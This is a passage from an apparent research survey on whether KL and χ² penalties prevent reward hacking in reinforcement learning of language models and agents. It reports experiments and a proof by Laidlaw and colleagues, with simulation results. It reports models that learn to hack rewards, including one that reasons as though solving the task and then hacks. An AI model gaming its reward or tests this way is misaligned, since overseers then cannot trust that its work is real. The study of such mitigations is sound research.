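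The experiments mostly support the reply. Golechha and colleagues found that all four of their models learned to hack at most of the KL penalty strengths up to 0.02 in the prompted version, although they learned faster when the penalty was weaker. In one pair of runs with similar hacking rates, the model with the stronger penalty more often reasoned as if it were solving the problem and then hacked anyway. Lyu and colleagues used no KL penalty but limited how far each update could move a token's probability, and hacks still became dominant within 300 steps.

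Starting from cautious behaviour may not help either. *Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha et al., 2026) studied a Qwen3-14B policy and argues that conservative training on existing data amplifies hacking once the model begins to learn from its own rollouts. Other ways of measuring closeness may work better. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang et al., 2026) found that the main directions in which training changes the weights shifted much more in runs that led to hacking than in clean ones. Restricting updates to the directions from a clean run delayed hacking on mathematics tasks.

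### Comparing outcomes instead of actions

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) argues for comparing policies by the situations they reach. In one of its simulations, a policy gives insulin to patients with diabetes, and the reward puts too much weight on saving money. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time looks almost the same as the base policy at every step, but over time the patients' glucose levels move far outside the healthy range.

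The small differences add up. In the earlier 1,000-step task, 0.01 nats per step separated near-certain failure from certain success. A penalty on the average divergence per step can miss this, but a penalty on the total would not, because the divergence between two policies' outcomes can never exceed the divergence between their whole sequences of actions. However, the total also includes harmless changes, such as different wording.

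Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalize differences in the *occupancy measure*, which is the distribution of states and actions that a policy visits. They also replace the KL divergence with the χ² divergence:

χ²(π ‖ p) = average of ( π/p − 1 ), over the states and actions that π visits

This grows much faster than KL when a policy visits situations that the base policy almost never reaches. Let r be the correlation, under the base policy, between the training reward and the true reward that the designers care about. Let G̃ and G be the trained policy's gains over the base policy in training reward and true reward, each measured in standard deviations. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

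G ≥ (1/r) · ( G̃ − √( (1 − r²) · χ² ) )

For example, if r is 0.8 and the training reward rises by one standard deviation, a χ² of 1 guarantees that the true reward rises by at least half a standard deviation. If χ² is 4, the bound is negative and guarantees no improvement. Almost none of the possible penalties on action probabilities can provide such a guarantee.

They also compared the penalties in simulations. These are the median true rewards over five runs at the best penalty strength, where numbers closer to zero are better:

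| Training | Traffic control (thousands) | Pandemic response | Glucose control (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| χ² penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |

The KL penalty on actions prevented the worst results in all three simulations, so keeping actions close to the base policy's can restrain hacks. But in the pandemic and glucose simulations, it left the policy about as good as the base policy, while the penalty on states and actions allowed real improvement. The two penalties are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single reply, because there are no later states to reach, but they differ for agents that use tools over many steps.

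It is less clear that this helps when the base model almost never succeeds. Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking as a fall in true reward below the base policy's level. That makes sense for insulin, where the base policy already keeps patients fairly healthy. But the model discussed earlier hacks with probability 10^−5 and solves the task with probability 10^−9. The KL-minimal policy hacks in 99.99% of rollouts and solves the task in the other 0.01%. If the true reward counts only real solutions, it has risen 100,000-fold, so by this definition no reward hacking has occurred.
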